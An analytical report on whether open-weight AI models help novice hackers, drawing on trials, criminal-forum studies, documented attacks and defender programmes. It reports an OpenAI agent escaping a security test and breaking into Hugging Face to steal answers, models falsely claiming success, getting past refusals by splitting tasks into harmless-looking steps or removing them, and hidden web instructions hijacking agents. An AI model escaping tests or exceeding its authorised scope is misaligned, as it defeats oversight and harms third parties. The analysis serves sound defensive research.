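The most direct test on beginners used models from mid-2025. In *Script Kiddie Uplift*, presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026, Che, Poveda and colleagues designed eight attack tasks that a script kiddie might realistically try. They split each task into small steps that looked harmless on their own, and experts checked that the steps were feasible. Ten models from four families rarely refused these steps, even though they identified the safety problem when asked about it separately. Most wrote complete, working code.

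The researchers then had 38 novices make 101 attempts at the tasks, either with code from the models or with only the internet. Those with the code got 0.88 steps further on average. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.16 to 1.71, so the real benefit could be anywhere from negligible to nearly two steps.

The group with the code completed more steps in seven of the eight tasks. If the code made no difference and each task were a coin toss, a split at least that lopsided would happen about 7 percent of the time. Che and colleagues combined the results task by task and estimated that a random person with the code would beat a random person without it 59 percent of the time. The interval, 46 to 72 percent, includes 50 percent, which would mean no effect. The trial is moderate but not strong evidence that these models helped beginners.

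The weakest participants seemed to gain the most. Among people who did tasks both ways, those below the 60th percentile closed 47 percent of their gap with the top performers. Part of this may be chance, since people who do unusually badly once tend to do better the next time anyway.

The researchers, not the novices, had broken the attacks into harmless-looking steps. A real beginner may not know the steps and would have to ask for the whole plan, which a closed model is more likely to refuse. An unrestricted model could help that beginner more than someone who already knows the steps, since closed models rarely refused to help with the individual steps.

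A later trial with an open-weight model found a much larger effect, though not on beginners. For *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recruited 40 people and paired them by penetration-testing experience. One person in each pair could use DeepSeek V4.1 Flash through Claude Code, Anthropic's coding harness, while the other could use no language model. The researchers chose this combination partly because it rarely refused permitted work on safety grounds. All 40 had a machine with the same standard attack tools and eight hours to get as far as they could into a test network. From outside, they could reach only the network's outer section.

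Experts checked each result and gave it between one and eight points for severity. People with the model averaged 65.95 points, compared with 26.75 for people without it, and scored higher in 18 of the 20 pairs. Thirteen of the 20 people with the model also got deep enough into the network to find a security problem on an internal machine, compared with three of the 20 without it. But the highest score, 158, went to somebody working without AI.

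Yu and colleagues also ran the model once without human help. It scored 76, higher than either group's average, but never got into the internal network. If that run was typical, a beginner who only gave the model a target could do about as well on the outer machines as the average participant with AI help. Getting further seems to have required human direction. The 20 people with the model intervened 1,131 times, and nearly half of those interventions told it what to do next.

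Few of the participants can have been complete beginners, because all 40, including those without AI, broke into the outer section. The averages don't show how the least experienced people did. No one in the trial used a closed model, so it measured the benefit of having AI at all, not the extra benefit of open weights.

People with the model were also worse at staying within the permitted targets. Fifteen of them acted against machines or networks that the rules put off limits, 505 times in total, though four people accounted for most of those. Two people without the model did so, eight times in total. An unskilled criminal might likewise hit victims by accident, as the botnet that disrupted much of the American web in 2016 probably did.

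### What criminals say to each other

Trials recruit and pay people to attack a network, so they can't show how many beginners would try it unprompted. Criminal forums are a better source. For *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) picked out 97,895 AI-related threads from November 2022 to December 2025 in the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre's archive of more than 100 million posts. They read about 3,200 of the threads closely, and one researcher read more than 20,000 further discussions. They later extended the study to 10 July 2026.

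Forum members were very interested in chatbots advertised for crime. They asked for free access, speculated about the future of hacking and posted conversations in which a chatbot talked about illegal subjects. Hughes and colleagues found no significant evidence that users had succeeded in using these tools to learn or to build working attack software. People claiming to be the developers of one well-known criminal chatbot admitted that it was just an unrestricted chatbot built on GPT-J 6B, an old open-weight model, and that anyone could get similar results elsewhere.

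Most of the people who benefited could already program. They used mainstream models for ordinary coding, often for their day jobs or hobbies, and could tell when the code was wrong. Beginners did better with ready-made scripts, which already worked and were often free. This is a serious obstacle to uplift, because a model that writes a mediocre attack tool is of little use to a beginner who can already download a good one.

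Many beginners also joined the forums to learn from other members and belong to a group. They had no interest in learning alone from a chatbot.

Safety restrictions made some difference. From late 2024, forum members complained that jailbreaks for the main closed models were hard to find and usually stopped working within days or a week. Some switched to open-weight models on their own machines, where a jailbreak keeps working, but found these slower, more demanding to run and generally much worse. In early 2026, members began using Claude in large numbers, again mostly for routine programming. Newcomers still complained that they couldn't get anything useful out of AI without expertise.

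AI had made more difference to fraud than to hacking. Members used it to fill websites with text, run fake social media accounts and talk to romance scam victims, none of which requires knowing how to break into a computer.

These findings apply only to forums that anyone can join. Closed criminal groups may behave differently, and someone with a profitable method has good reason to keep quiet about it. The researchers reply that forum members normally sell or share techniques that work, and that they saw no such trade in AI hacking methods. That is reasonable, but the data stops a month before Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, so the forum members' low opinion of open-weight models was about weaker ones.

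### Documented attacks

The clearest case of a low-skilled attacker comes from a campaign that ran from 11 January to 18 February 2026. AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) describes how one Russian-speaking person or very small group got into more than 600 corporate firewalls in over 55 countries. The attacker didn't need an exploit, because the firewalls' login pages were open to the internet and protected only by weak passwords. AI models wrote the attack plans and a large collection of scripts. In several organisations, the attacker stole the complete database of login details and then targeted the backups, as criminals often do before a ransomware attack.

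AWS rates the attacker's ability as low to medium. The attacker could run standard tools but could not repair a failed exploit, and gave up on patched targets. AI therefore let this attacker produce as much as a larger team without gaining its skill. The attacker used at least two commercial AI services, which AWS does not name. These probably ran closed models, though companies also sell access to open-weight ones.

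In August 2025, Anthropic described two criminals who had used Claude. One, whom Anthropic considered sophisticated, stole data from at least 17 organisations and threatened to publish it unless they paid. This criminal used Claude to help break in, to analyse the victims' financial records and suggest how much to demand, and to write the ransom notes. The other sold ransomware for $400 to $1,200 a copy and apparently lacked the skill to build it without Claude, which is a closed model.

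Anthropic has also published figures on 832 accounts that it banned for malicious hacking. Raj (2026), in *Can AI Make Anyone a Hacker?*, reports that the share Anthropic rated medium or high risk rose from 33 to 56 percent in a year. This doesn't show that there were more attackers, because the share could have risen if Anthropic got better at spotting dangerous users or stopped pursuing minor offenders. The figures also leave out everyone who uses other models.

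In November 2025, Google reported one of the few attacks with a named open-weight model. Hackers from Russian military intelligence had targeted Ukraine with malicious software that used Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder to generate commands to run on the victim's computer. The hackers were experienced, and they used a copy of the model hosted on Hugging Face rather than one on a private machine. In the same report, Google warned that a growing underground market in AI tools was lowering the barrier for less skilled criminals. This warning doesn't necessarily contradict the Cambridge findings, because Google was describing what sellers offered, while Hughes and colleagues looked for buyers who had succeeded.

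The ransomware case that Bitdefender published on 3 November 2026 is harder to classify. *3AM Hits European Schools*, by Baciu, describes an attack on a British school by an affiliate of the ransomware group 3AM, meaning someone who attacks with the group's software in return for a share of the proceeds. The attacker then linked the school's user account system to those of other schools to reach them too. The attacker relied almost entirely on tools that come with Windows or that anyone can download.

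Baciu inferred mainly from the timing that a model was involved. After a command failed, the next attempt followed within 40 to 101 seconds, even when the attacker had completely rewritten the command. Moving on to a new task took several minutes. This pattern would fit a person choosing each task and a model correcting the errors. The attacker also made mistakes about details of a backup program that would be typical of a model writing from memory.

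Bitdefender never had access to the attacker's computer, so Baciu couldn't tell which model the attacker used, whether it ran locally, or whether the attacker was just copying text in and out of a chatbot. The attacker's skill is also uncertain, though an affiliate already working with a ransomware group is probably not a beginner.

| Case | Model | Open-weight? | Operator | What the AI did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
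| Extortion of 17 organisations, 2025 | Claude | No | Sophisticated criminal | Helped break in, set ransoms, wrote notes |
| Ransomware seller, 2025 | Claude | No | Apparently unable to build it alone | Wrote the ransomware |
| Russian attack on Ukraine, 2025 | Qwen2.5-Coder | Yes, but hosted | State hackers | Wrote commands during the attack |
| 600 firewalls, 2026 | At least two commercial services | Unknown, probably not | Low to medium skill | Planned attacks, wrote tools |
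| 3AM attack on schools, 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Ransomware affiliate | Probably corrected failed commands |

None of these cases shows an unskilled person privately running an open-weight model and causing serious harm with it. The low-skilled attackers apparently got what they needed from closed services, despite the safeguards. This weakens the case that the attacks so far needed open weights, but it also shows demand that open-weight models could meet if closed ones became stricter.

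### Victims, money and arrest

Besides breaking in, a criminal who wants money has to find a victim who can pay, persuade them to do so, and move the payment without being traced by the police. Hughes and colleagues consider technical skill fairly marginal to most online crime for profit. In their account, criminal businesses more often struggle with dull work such as administration, handling customers and turning the proceeds into usable cash. In 2026, a typical forum member would announce a program they had finished with AI's help, then complain that it wasn't making any money.

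Models can help with some of this, as Claude did when it suggested ransom amounts. Beginners can also get help from other criminals. A ransomware group may handle negotiations and payments for an affiliate, much as booters handled the servers for their customers. But the group and the affiliate have to trust each other.

Avoiding arrest takes consistent care, and a beginner may not know which mistakes matter. The firewall attacker left plans, stolen passwords and victims' details on a server anyone could access, which is how Amazon learned so much about the campaign.

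These obstacles matter much less to people who don't want money. A teenager who wants to knock out a school's network, or an activist who wants to embarrass a company, has no payment to launder. So if AI brings in many new attackers, more of them may be vandals than extortionists.

### Lambert's argument and the replies

Anthropic's report on GLM-5.3, published on 29 September 2026, set off a public argument about the lack of clear cases. Fasano and colleagues judged that the model's weak safeguards "significantly increase the cyber capabilities available to malicious actors", though they added that defenders could benefit too. Risky Business reports that the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, had already warned similarly in June that AI was increasing the speed, scale and sophistication of threats.

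The argument was also about money and control. Newsroom America's *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026) describes it as a dispute between Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who wants more American open models, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who favours caution. Nvidia sells chips to people who run models, and Anthropic sells access to closed models.

Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, published the best-known reply to the warnings on 6 October. By then GLM-5.3 had been available to download for more than a month, and nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to it, according to the Donweb article *GLM-5.3*. Lambert argued that if Mythos Preview had leaked as an open-weight model in April, "the world would have been more or less fine". Lambert expected a clear increase in security incidents, but as a faster continuation of existing trends rather than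 a sudden jump. In this view, the warnings of crippling attacks were a testable prediction that was on course to be wrong.

Critics objected that nobody serious had predicted a disaster. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, replied with quotations from April. The podcast host Rob Wiblin had said that it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got Mythos. Anthropic had written that the fallout from such abilities spreading "could be severe". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz had expected chaos, because attackers would have had unknown flaws to exploit in nearly all software. Lambert was therefore responding to real predictions, although Anthropic's wording was much more cautious than Wiblin's.

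A better objection to the comparison with April is that defenders had a head start. Between Mythos Preview's announcement and Anthropic's report, selected defenders used the model to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. Attackers with GLM-5.3 therefore faced software that defenders had been checking for months. If Mythos had been released openly in April, attackers and defenders would have started at the same time. A quiet September therefore doesn't show that April would have been quiet too, though it is hard to say how much difference the head start made.

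Others thought the danger from open-weight models had arrived even earlier. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe argued that attackers could use such models to secretly find unknown flaws and to run long scams with almost no human supervision. But Saxe also thought the debate focused too much on denying attackers access to frontier models.

### The disclosures of October 2026

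Two weeks after Lambert's first essay, a series of critical vulnerabilities that some people called "Black October" became public. The most serious were in PHP, a programming language used by a large share of the world's websites. An attacker could use one of them to take control of the computer hosting a site.

Public evidence links the discovery of the critical PHP flaw to closed models. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* credits the security company Calif with finding it using OpenAI's closed GPT-5.6 Sol. Another company, Wiz, independently found and reported both flaws that PHP's maintainers fixed. *The Hackening* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces an account by Dan Lorenc, whose team found the same problem after asking a frontier model to "find bad vulnerabilities in PHP". A beginner could have typed that prompt, but the team ran it through its own harness and knew how to check the answer.

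The fix was due on 21 October, but details got out more than six hours early. The Internet Archive and several other sites went offline, and the message board 4chan stopped accepting posts. Amazon had seen attackers using the flaw since 17 October. Neither OpenAI nor Mowshowitz identifies those attackers or says how they learned of the flaw. They may have found it with a closed model, an open-weight one or no AI at all, so the attacks should not be counted as harm from open-weight models.

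The only documented use of local models that week was defensive. Staff at the Internet Archive had Claude write fixes for their older versions of PHP, then used models on their own machines to test the fixes with simulated attacks. The site was back online within a day.

Mowshowitz compared the episode to the Y2K problem, which could have gone badly without the work people did to prevent it. On 25 October, in *Kimi K3.1 Pro, the new cyber reality, and Muse musings*, a podcast with Florian Brand, Lambert (2026) asked whether the two of them had been wrong about open-weight models. Five days later, Lambert still largely stood by the original claim but was "nervous about it". "Fine" now seemed the wrong word for a costly, forced change in how the industry handles software, at least for readers who had not expected any disruption.

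By the end of October, Lambert and Mowshowitz both expected a difficult period for people who run software. Their disagreement had narrowed mainly to how bad it would get, and neither had evidence that open-weight models had caused what had happened so far.

### Why few reported cases prove little

When someone misuses a closed model, the developer has a record of the account and the requests. Anthropic could study 832 malicious accounts because they were on its own service. A model run on a private computer leaves the developer no such record, and investigators usually see only what happened on the victim's machines. They may recognise the style of AI-written code or the timing of a model's retries, as Bitdefender did, but be unable to identify the model.

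Investigators could identify the model in the attack on Ukraine because the malicious software contacted a hosted copy by name. Otherwise they depend on luck, such as when an attacker leaves a server unprotected or police seize a computer after an arrest. The list of known cases is therefore biased towards closed models and careless criminals. Closed models may really have been more popular, as the forum research suggests, but the list can't show by how much.

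Attacks also come to light slowly. In the 2012 study of Windows computers, attacks on undisclosed flaws typically lasted about ten months. Lambert's first essay appeared just over a month after GLM-5.3's weights were released.

Suppose criminals carried out N serious attacks with an open-weight model in that time, and investigators had an independent probability a of publicly linking each one to the model. The chance that nobody would have heard of a single case is

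(1 − a)^N

If a is 2 percent, an illustrative figure, the chance that none of 50 attacks would be attributed is about 36 percent. With 300 attacks, it falls to about one in 430. The lack of reports in early October was therefore fairly good evidence against a flood of attacks but weak evidence against several dozen. It was even better evidence against the worst predictions, because people would notice failing banks and hospitals without knowing which model was responsible. None of this is evidence of hidden attacks, which would look the same as no attacks.

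Counting all attacks would avoid having to attribute each one, and a sharp rise after a model's release would suggest a link. But a rise in the autumn of 2026 would be hard to tie to one release, because GLM-5.3 came out in late August, the PHP flaws became public in October, and Kimi K3.1 Pro came out on 4 November. Attacks on a flaw also multiply once it is public, whoever found it, so a rise that autumn could have come from closed models' discoveries, from open-weight models or from both.

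## Where the comparison with hacking tools holds and where it fails

Unrestricted models spread much as hacking tools did, because a few skilled people build them and many others copy them. But a model can work out why an attack failed and try something else, whereas a script stops if the flaw it targets has been patched. This difference matters most for organisations that install fixes slowly and for software that nobody has checked carefully. Defenders have kept up well so far, but mostly while they had better models than attackers.

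| Point | Exploit collection, 2003 | Capable open-weight model, 2026 | Does the comparison hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the skill | A few exploit authors | Model developers and harness builders | Yes |
| Copying | Free | Free | Yes |
| Defensive use | Penetration testing | Finding flaws, investigating break-ins | Yes |
| Early alarm | Ran ahead of the harm | Has run ahead of the known harm | Probably |
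| Range | One flaw per exploit | Many kinds of weakness | No |
| After a failed attempt | The user has to work out why | The model can often work out why | No |
| After a fix | The exploit fails on updated machines | The model can look for another flaw | Partly |
| Hardware | Almost any computer | A gaming card for small models, far more for strong ones | No |

### How the tools spread

Someone who attacks with GLM-5.3 doesn't need to understand the work they rely on, just as someone who used Metasploit in 2003 didn't need to understand the exploits other people had written for it. The GLM-5.3 attacker relies on Z.ai, on whoever removed the model's refusals and usually on whoever wrote the harness.

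Unlike an exploit, which stays the same until somebody rewrites it, a harness can improve when newer models come out, even if its author does nothing. In *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security*, Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026) mention cochise, a harness Happe and Cito built for testing company networks. Its success rate rose by a factor of 16 to 25 with the generation of models that began to appear around November 2025.

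Defenders use both kinds of tool. Penetration testers have long relied on Metasploit, and *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) argues for training AI agents in offensive skills for defensive use.

In both cases, the early warnings also exceeded the early harm. Donn Parker conceded a month after SATAN's release that his predictions had not come true, and Nathan Lambert replied to the warnings about GLM-5.3 after about a month. But a month is too short to settle the matter. WannaCry, which used EternalBlue, began more than three weeks after the exploit leaked.

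### One person and one patched server

Suppose Sam, who has no technical training, wants to break into the web server of a small mail-order company. The company's administrator has installed every available update.

In 2003, Sam downloads a collection of exploits, picks one that matches the software on a company's server and enters the server's address. The exploit fails. Sam can't tell whether the company has fixed the flaw, the server runs a different version or one of the settings was wrong. The other exploits fail too. Sam can wait for somebody to publish a new one, but finding a company that hasn't installed its updates is quicker.

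In 2026, Sam gives the same address to an unrestricted copy of GLM-5.3 in a harness that somebody else built. The model can try the old exploits, find that the server is patched and look for other weaknesses. A patched server may still have a guessable password, and it may run shop software that the company wrote itself and that no supplier updates.

A common mistake in such code is failing to check who is requesting an invoice, which lets customers open each other's. The security company Semgrep tested whether models could find this kind of flaw, and SC Media UK reports that GLM-5.2 found them for about $0.17 each. On a measure that combines missed flaws and false alarms, it scored 39 percent, compared with 37 percent for the best Claude model tested. Both scores are low, and Sam would usually have to probe the shop from outside, without the code.

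The model could also look for unreported flaws in the server software. PentesterLab (2026) reports that Winfunc used GLM-5.1 and GLM-5.2 to find six such flaws in NGINX, a widely used web server program. But Winfunc is a security firm, and someone still has to turn a flaw into a working exploit.

The clearest example of a model persisting after failure is the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, in which closed OpenAI models took about 17,600 actions over four or five days, averaging two or three a minute. Most of them failed, according to Fortune (2026), but together they gradually opened a way in. Hugging Face pointed to "the speed at which failed paths can be replaced". Open-weight models have shown the same behaviour on a smaller scale, as when GLM-5.3 diagnosed its own crashes while attacking Firefox.

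Sam can still get stuck. The model may wrongly report that an attack succeeded, and Sam has no way to check. Thousands of failed attempts may also alert the administrator. Happe and colleagues add that a website can contain hidden instructions that could hijack Sam's AI agent and make it attack a stranger's site.

The closest real case is the low-skilled attacker who broke into more than 600 firewalls in early 2026. AWS reported that the attacker moved on from well-defended targets to easier ones; Sam had done the same in 2003. The models available in early 2026 were weaker than GLM-5.3. Neither of the two trials with human participants tested novices using an open-weight model against a patched, monitored server, so Sam's chances are unknown. They are probably poor against a well-run server with standard software and much better against one with custom code.

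### How exploits expire and models persist

An exploit loses value as people install the fix. Suppose an attacker gets new exploits for some product at an average rate of λ per day, and each works on a given server for an average of T days before the fix arrives. The average number of working exploits on hand is

λ × T

and if they arrive at random, the chance of having at least one at any moment is

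1 − e^(−λT)

A collection of exploits that nobody updates gains no new ones (λ = 0), so it stops working once server owners have fixed the flaws it relies on. If a model produces one new exploit every 60 days on average and a server's owner takes 30 days to get and install each fix, the attacker has a working exploit about 39 percent of the time. If the owner takes seven days, that falls to 11 percent. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how fast patching still helps against an attacker whose model keeps producing new exploits.

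Like AI models, Metasploit gave its users a continuing supply of exploits, because contributors kept adding them. But those users depended on other people to find the flaws, and most of the flaws were already public by the time their exploits were added. A model can write an exploit for a flaw that only its user knows about.

An attacker with a model will also find fewer flaws in a program once defenders have run the same model on it and fixed what it found. The size of this effect is disputed. Withers (2025), in *Tipping the Scales*, a report for the Center for a New American Security, considers the flaws in complex software effectively inexhaustible, at least with today's methods of writing it. The backlog is large. Fort reports that AISLE's system found all 12 of the flaws fixed in one security release of OpenSSL, a heavily examined encryption library, and that some of the flaws it found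 in OpenSSL were more than 25 years old.

Hardware limits who can search for software flaws more than who can attack. An amateur could run a 2003 exploit on any computer, whereas the strongest open-weight models need equipment that an amateur can't afford. But an exploit that a large model has written is an ordinary small program. A criminal group with a data centre could search for flaws and sell the exploits to amateurs, who could run them on any computer, as in 2003.

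### Why history might reassure

Defenders have adapted to automated attacks before. Withers recounts that when worms began to spread in the 1980s, defenders built programs that automatically recognised known threats, and later ones that could spot unfamiliar threats. Automatic browser updates made most exploit kits obsolete. Most novices with attack tools caused nuisances, and penetration testers used the same tools to improve their clients' security.

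TrustedSec, a security consultancy, recalls a time when Metasploit included working browser exploits. It thinks most organisations still have more to fear from stolen passwords, phishing and old flaws than from new flaws that AI finds. Pesoli and colleagues cite supporting figures from Verizon's 2025 report on data breaches, in which 20 percent of breaches began with an exploited flaw, 16 percent with phishing and 22 percent with misused login details, which let an attacker in without an exploit.

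The best precedent for making software flaws easy to find is the fuzzer, a program that feeds odd inputs to software until something crashes. Fuzzers spread widely before language models did, and they made some kinds of flaw much easier to find. The best exploits stayed expensive because turning a crash into a reliable attack still took rare skill. The comparison holds as long as that step remains hard, but GLM-5.3, unlike fuzzers, can write exploits for at least some targets.

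### Why history might mislead

In 1995, CERT could tell administrators exactly which flaws SATAN looked for and how to fix them, but nobody can write such a list for a model. Happe and colleagues see a similar problem with disclosure. Someone who publishes a general attack agent doesn't know whom to warn, whereas someone who has written an exploit can warn the software's maker and wait for a fix before publishing it.

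Happe and colleagues also argue that every older tool had some limit that offset its dangers. Metasploit gave many more people access to exploits, but it contained a fixed set and the user chose the target. A network scanner can do great damage in a power plant, but few people can reach the plant's network. With an AI agent, it is hard to predict what the tool will do, how much damage it will cause and who will use it, all at the same time. They expect this to favour attackers in the short term, though it may help defenders eventually. Their argument is conceptual, and they don't measure the size of the effect.

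Models also remove a protection that small organisations never had to think about. In 2003, few attackers would have spent weeks writing an exploit for one mail-order company's custom-built online shop. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* argues that attackers can now attack niche and custom systems that used to take too much manual work. For Sam's target, flaws in its custom code may matter more than any flaw in its standard software.

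Defenders had years to adapt to earlier tools such as exploit kits. Open-weight models now match closed ones within months, and GLM-5.3 turned Firefox fixes into working attacks in two days or less. Browser makers can respond by releasing updates more often, but a hospital may wait months for a scanner's manufacturer to approve a fix. WannaCry hit English hospitals two months after Microsoft released a fix.

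The history of hacking tools is therefore a fairly good guide for phones, browsers and other products that update themselves, but a poor one for organisations that patch slowly or depend on code that nobody else uses. Some of these organisations provide essential services.

### What defenders have gained

Having to cover every route mattered less to defenders when security tools cost almost nothing to run, because they could run them everywhere. Withers points out that the strongest AI models cost real money every time. If checking one part of a system costs c, a defender with N parts pays

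c × N

while an attacker who tries only k of them pays c × k. At one cent per check, a defender can cover 10,000 parts for $100. At $100 per check, the defender needs $1 million, and an attacker who tries 20 parts pays $2,000. The maker of a popular program can spread its cost over millions of users, but Sam's mail-order company would have to pay for its own code alone. Withers also notes that the price of any given level of ability has fallen at least tenfold a year since 2020, which helps both sides.

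An unreliable tool is also riskier for defenders than for attackers, because a bad fix can take defenders' own systems offline. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that the lack of standard ways to check the quality of AI tools discourages their use in critical sectors.

Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, measured how the need to keep a service running affects defenders' success. They staged 23 matches between two teams of AI agents, all using Claude Sonnet 4. Each team had 15 minutes to protect its own machine and break into an identical one. Defending agents fixed at least one flaw 54.3 percent of the time, while attacking agents got in 28.3 percent of the time. But defenders fixed a flaw and kept the service fully available only 23.9 percent of the time, and they did both while preventing any intrusion 15.2 percent of the time. Neither of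 these stricter rates differed significantly from the attackers' rate.

This is weak evidence for either side. The defending agents had full control of their machines from the start, and fixing one flaw is easier than securing a machine that has several. The study also had only 46 results per role, so it could have missed a real difference. Some of the researchers work for Alias Robotics, which developed the software that ran the agents.

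The largest body of real-world evidence comes from Project Glasswing, which gave selected companies early access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compares 13 American organisations that had access with 267 Chinese firms that didn't. Relative to the Chinese firms, those with access more than doubled the number of vulnerabilities they disclosed, an increase of about 36 per firm each month. The number of flaws their own staff found rose from about four a month to 32.

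Companies with access found more flaws with no visible slowdown in how they handled outside reports, and Mosk could rule out a slowdown of more than about 13 percent. But the data cover only flaws that companies had fixed and disclosed, so they may leave out a long queue of flaws still waiting to be fixed. Most of the 10,000 serious flaws that Anthropic's partners found in the first month were still undisclosed when Anthropic reported that total.

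The share of these companies' vulnerabilities that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by 0.9 percentage points relative to the Chinese firms, from a starting level of 1.4 percent. In Mosk's comparison with large firms outside China, the number of exploited vulnerabilities did not change, so the share fell because there were more disclosures. The extra disclosures apparently didn't help attackers, but there is no sign that attacks became rarer. Attackers also lacked a comparable open-weight model for most of the period, and the study doesn't show whether users installed the fixes. It measures how much large companies benefit from having a model before attackers do, so it doesn't show what happens when both sides have the same model.

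Smaller projects have struggled more. Happe and colleagues describe how people flooded curl, the data-transfer program, with AI-written reports of flaws that didn't exist. The share of valid reports fell from a long-term 15 percent to 5 percent in 2025, and early in 2026 the project stopped paying for reports. The reports then improved so much that maintainers were spending hours a day on good ones. Mozilla, which has far more staff, fixed 423 security flaws in Firefox in April 2026, compared with an average of 21.5 a month in 2025.

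### Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2

The intrusion at Hugging Face from 9 to 13 July 2026 is the best-documented case of an open-weight model helping defenders. An OpenAI agent had escaped from a security test and, according to PentesterLab, was trying to steal the answers. It got in through the system that processes uploaded datasets, collected login details and spread through several groups of internal servers over a weekend. Hugging Face's own AI-assisted monitoring detected signs of the break-in.

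The staff then had to analyze more than 17,000 recorded actions. Closed models rejected the records, so the staff ran GLM-5.2 on their own machines. (Happe and colleagues identify the preferred closed model as Anthropic's Opus.) According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the staff used GLM-5.2 to reconstruct the timeline, list the login details the intruder had touched and separate real damage from decoys. This took hours instead of the usual days, and no stolen login details left the company's systems.

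GLM-5.2 helped with the investigation, but the staff closed the way in, rebuilt the affected servers and replaced the login details. The model's advantage over the closed ones was that it was available and didn't refuse, not that it was better at the work. Hugging Face earns money from hosting such models, so it has an interest in this account, although it also wrote that the episode is no argument against safeguards on hosted models. The company also had the experts and hardware to run a large model at short notice, which Sam's mail-order company would not have.

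### Whether experts or novices gain more

If everyone had the same model, experts would probably gain more than other users against difficult targets. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reports that early users of the strongest hacking models found that the models may still need a lot of human expertise to work well. Risky Business judged in June 2026 that open-weight models speed up expert users but can't run a whole campaign on request. An expert who attacked the mail-order company with Sam's model would notice when it was repeating the same steps or had reported a flaw that didn't exist.

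Novices may gain more compared with what they could do before, especially against easy targets. Risky Business describes a young man in Addis Ababa who broke into at least 14 companies by giving vague instructions to Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. He was careless enough to edit his CV, which had his full name on it, on a server he was attacking from. In more than 1,000 sessions, the two models flagged only ten violations of their rules. Risky Business thinks he could now do the same with the open-weight Qwen 3.6, though nobody has tested that.

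The total effect depends on how many experts and how many novices attempt break-ins. Suppose a model lets each expert break into 20 more organisations a year and each novice into one more. If there are 100 active novices for every expert, the novices add five times as many break-ins as the experts. If most novices soon give up and fewer than 20 per expert remain active, the experts add more. Break-ins by experts would probably also do more harm, because experts can reach better-defended targets and know what to do once inside.

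An expert who gets a model past a particular kind of server can also package the working setup for others, and then Sam no longer needs to recognize when the model is stuck. Happe and colleagues worry about a related problem among defenders. If AI takes over the simple tasks on which beginners learn, the profession could end up with its own script kiddies, who can run powerful agents but don't know what to do when the agents fail.

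## What developers, hosts, defenders and governments can do

Developers can decide who gets a model only until they publish its weights. After that, defenders have to do most of the useful work. They need to fix their software before attackers get a comparable model, or limit the damage if they can't fix it in time. Governments have few rules for open-weight models, and no country can stop a developer in another country from publishing one.

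### Before release: testing, delay and withholding

A developer can test how dangerous a model would be with its refusals removed, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss-120b. Outside testers can help if they have enough time. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) recounts that the British and American institutes published their assessment of Kimi K3 on 23 July 2026, when Moonshot had already scheduled the release of the weights for 27 July. Four days was too little time for defenders to prepare, and the institutes had no power to postpone the release.

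The delay between announcing a model and publishing its weights has varied widely. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* lists 264 days for the largest version of OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019, 11 days for Kimi K3, and none for Llama 3.1, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss. In August 2026, Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* quotes Gabriel Wagner, an AI governance researcher, who knew of no earlier case of a Chinese lab publicly citing safety as the reason for such a delay.

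During the two weeks, selected security partners tested the model in controlled environments, and Z.ai reserved its most sensitive exploit features for them. But other customers could use GLM-5.3 through Z.ai's services from the start, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis. The delay kept attackers from running the model privately, but they could still try to misuse it through the services Z.ai supervised.

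Z.ai also published a list of 2,436 vulnerabilities that its models had found in 269 open-source projects, the oldest dating from 1981. Axios describes more than 1,000 of them as critical or high severity, while SemiAnalysis counts 1,097 as medium to high, so it is unclear how many were dangerous. Z.ai offered to scan other open-source projects too.

Two weeks is long enough to deliver a finished fix to most computers that update themselves, but rarely long enough to find a flaw, write a fix, test it and install it everywhere. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* gives a formula for the chance that a defender with early access has protection in place before attackers find a substitute and before the public release:

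μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

Here μ is the rate at which defenders put protection in place, λ is the rate at which attackers get a substitute, and τ is the length of the head start in years. In the paper's main example, defenders need about five months on average and attackers about a year. A two-week head start works only 9 percent of the time, compared with 70 percent for a full year. But if a defender needs only two weeks on average, as a browser maker might, a two-week head start works 62 percent of the time. The values of μ and λ are assumptions, since nobody has measured them.

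OpenAI and Anthropic chose a more lasting restriction. Both require organisations to register before using the models that are best at exploiting software, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

A developer's interests may differ from the public's. A company that sells subscriptions may restrict a model for longer than security requires, while one that gives weights away to win users may publish too early because any attacks would harm strangers.

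### During the lag: early access for defenders

Anthropic's Project Glasswing has given selected defenders early access to Mythos Preview since April 2026, and OpenAI runs a comparable programme called Daybreak. At first, both companies chose their own partners. ChinaTechNews' *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a repost of a CNBC report, cites two people who said in July that the US government had started deciding who could use the newest models. A White House official denied that the government approves companies' releases.

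Glasswing's partners found flaws much faster than the software industry could fix and disclose them. On 14 July the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that checks flaws found with AI, ranks them by urgency and passes them to the government and to operators of critical infrastructure. The announcement included no figures on how quickly anyone fixed the flaws.

Whether early access leaves enough time depends on a simple sum:

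spare time = lag + release delay − time to find, fix and install

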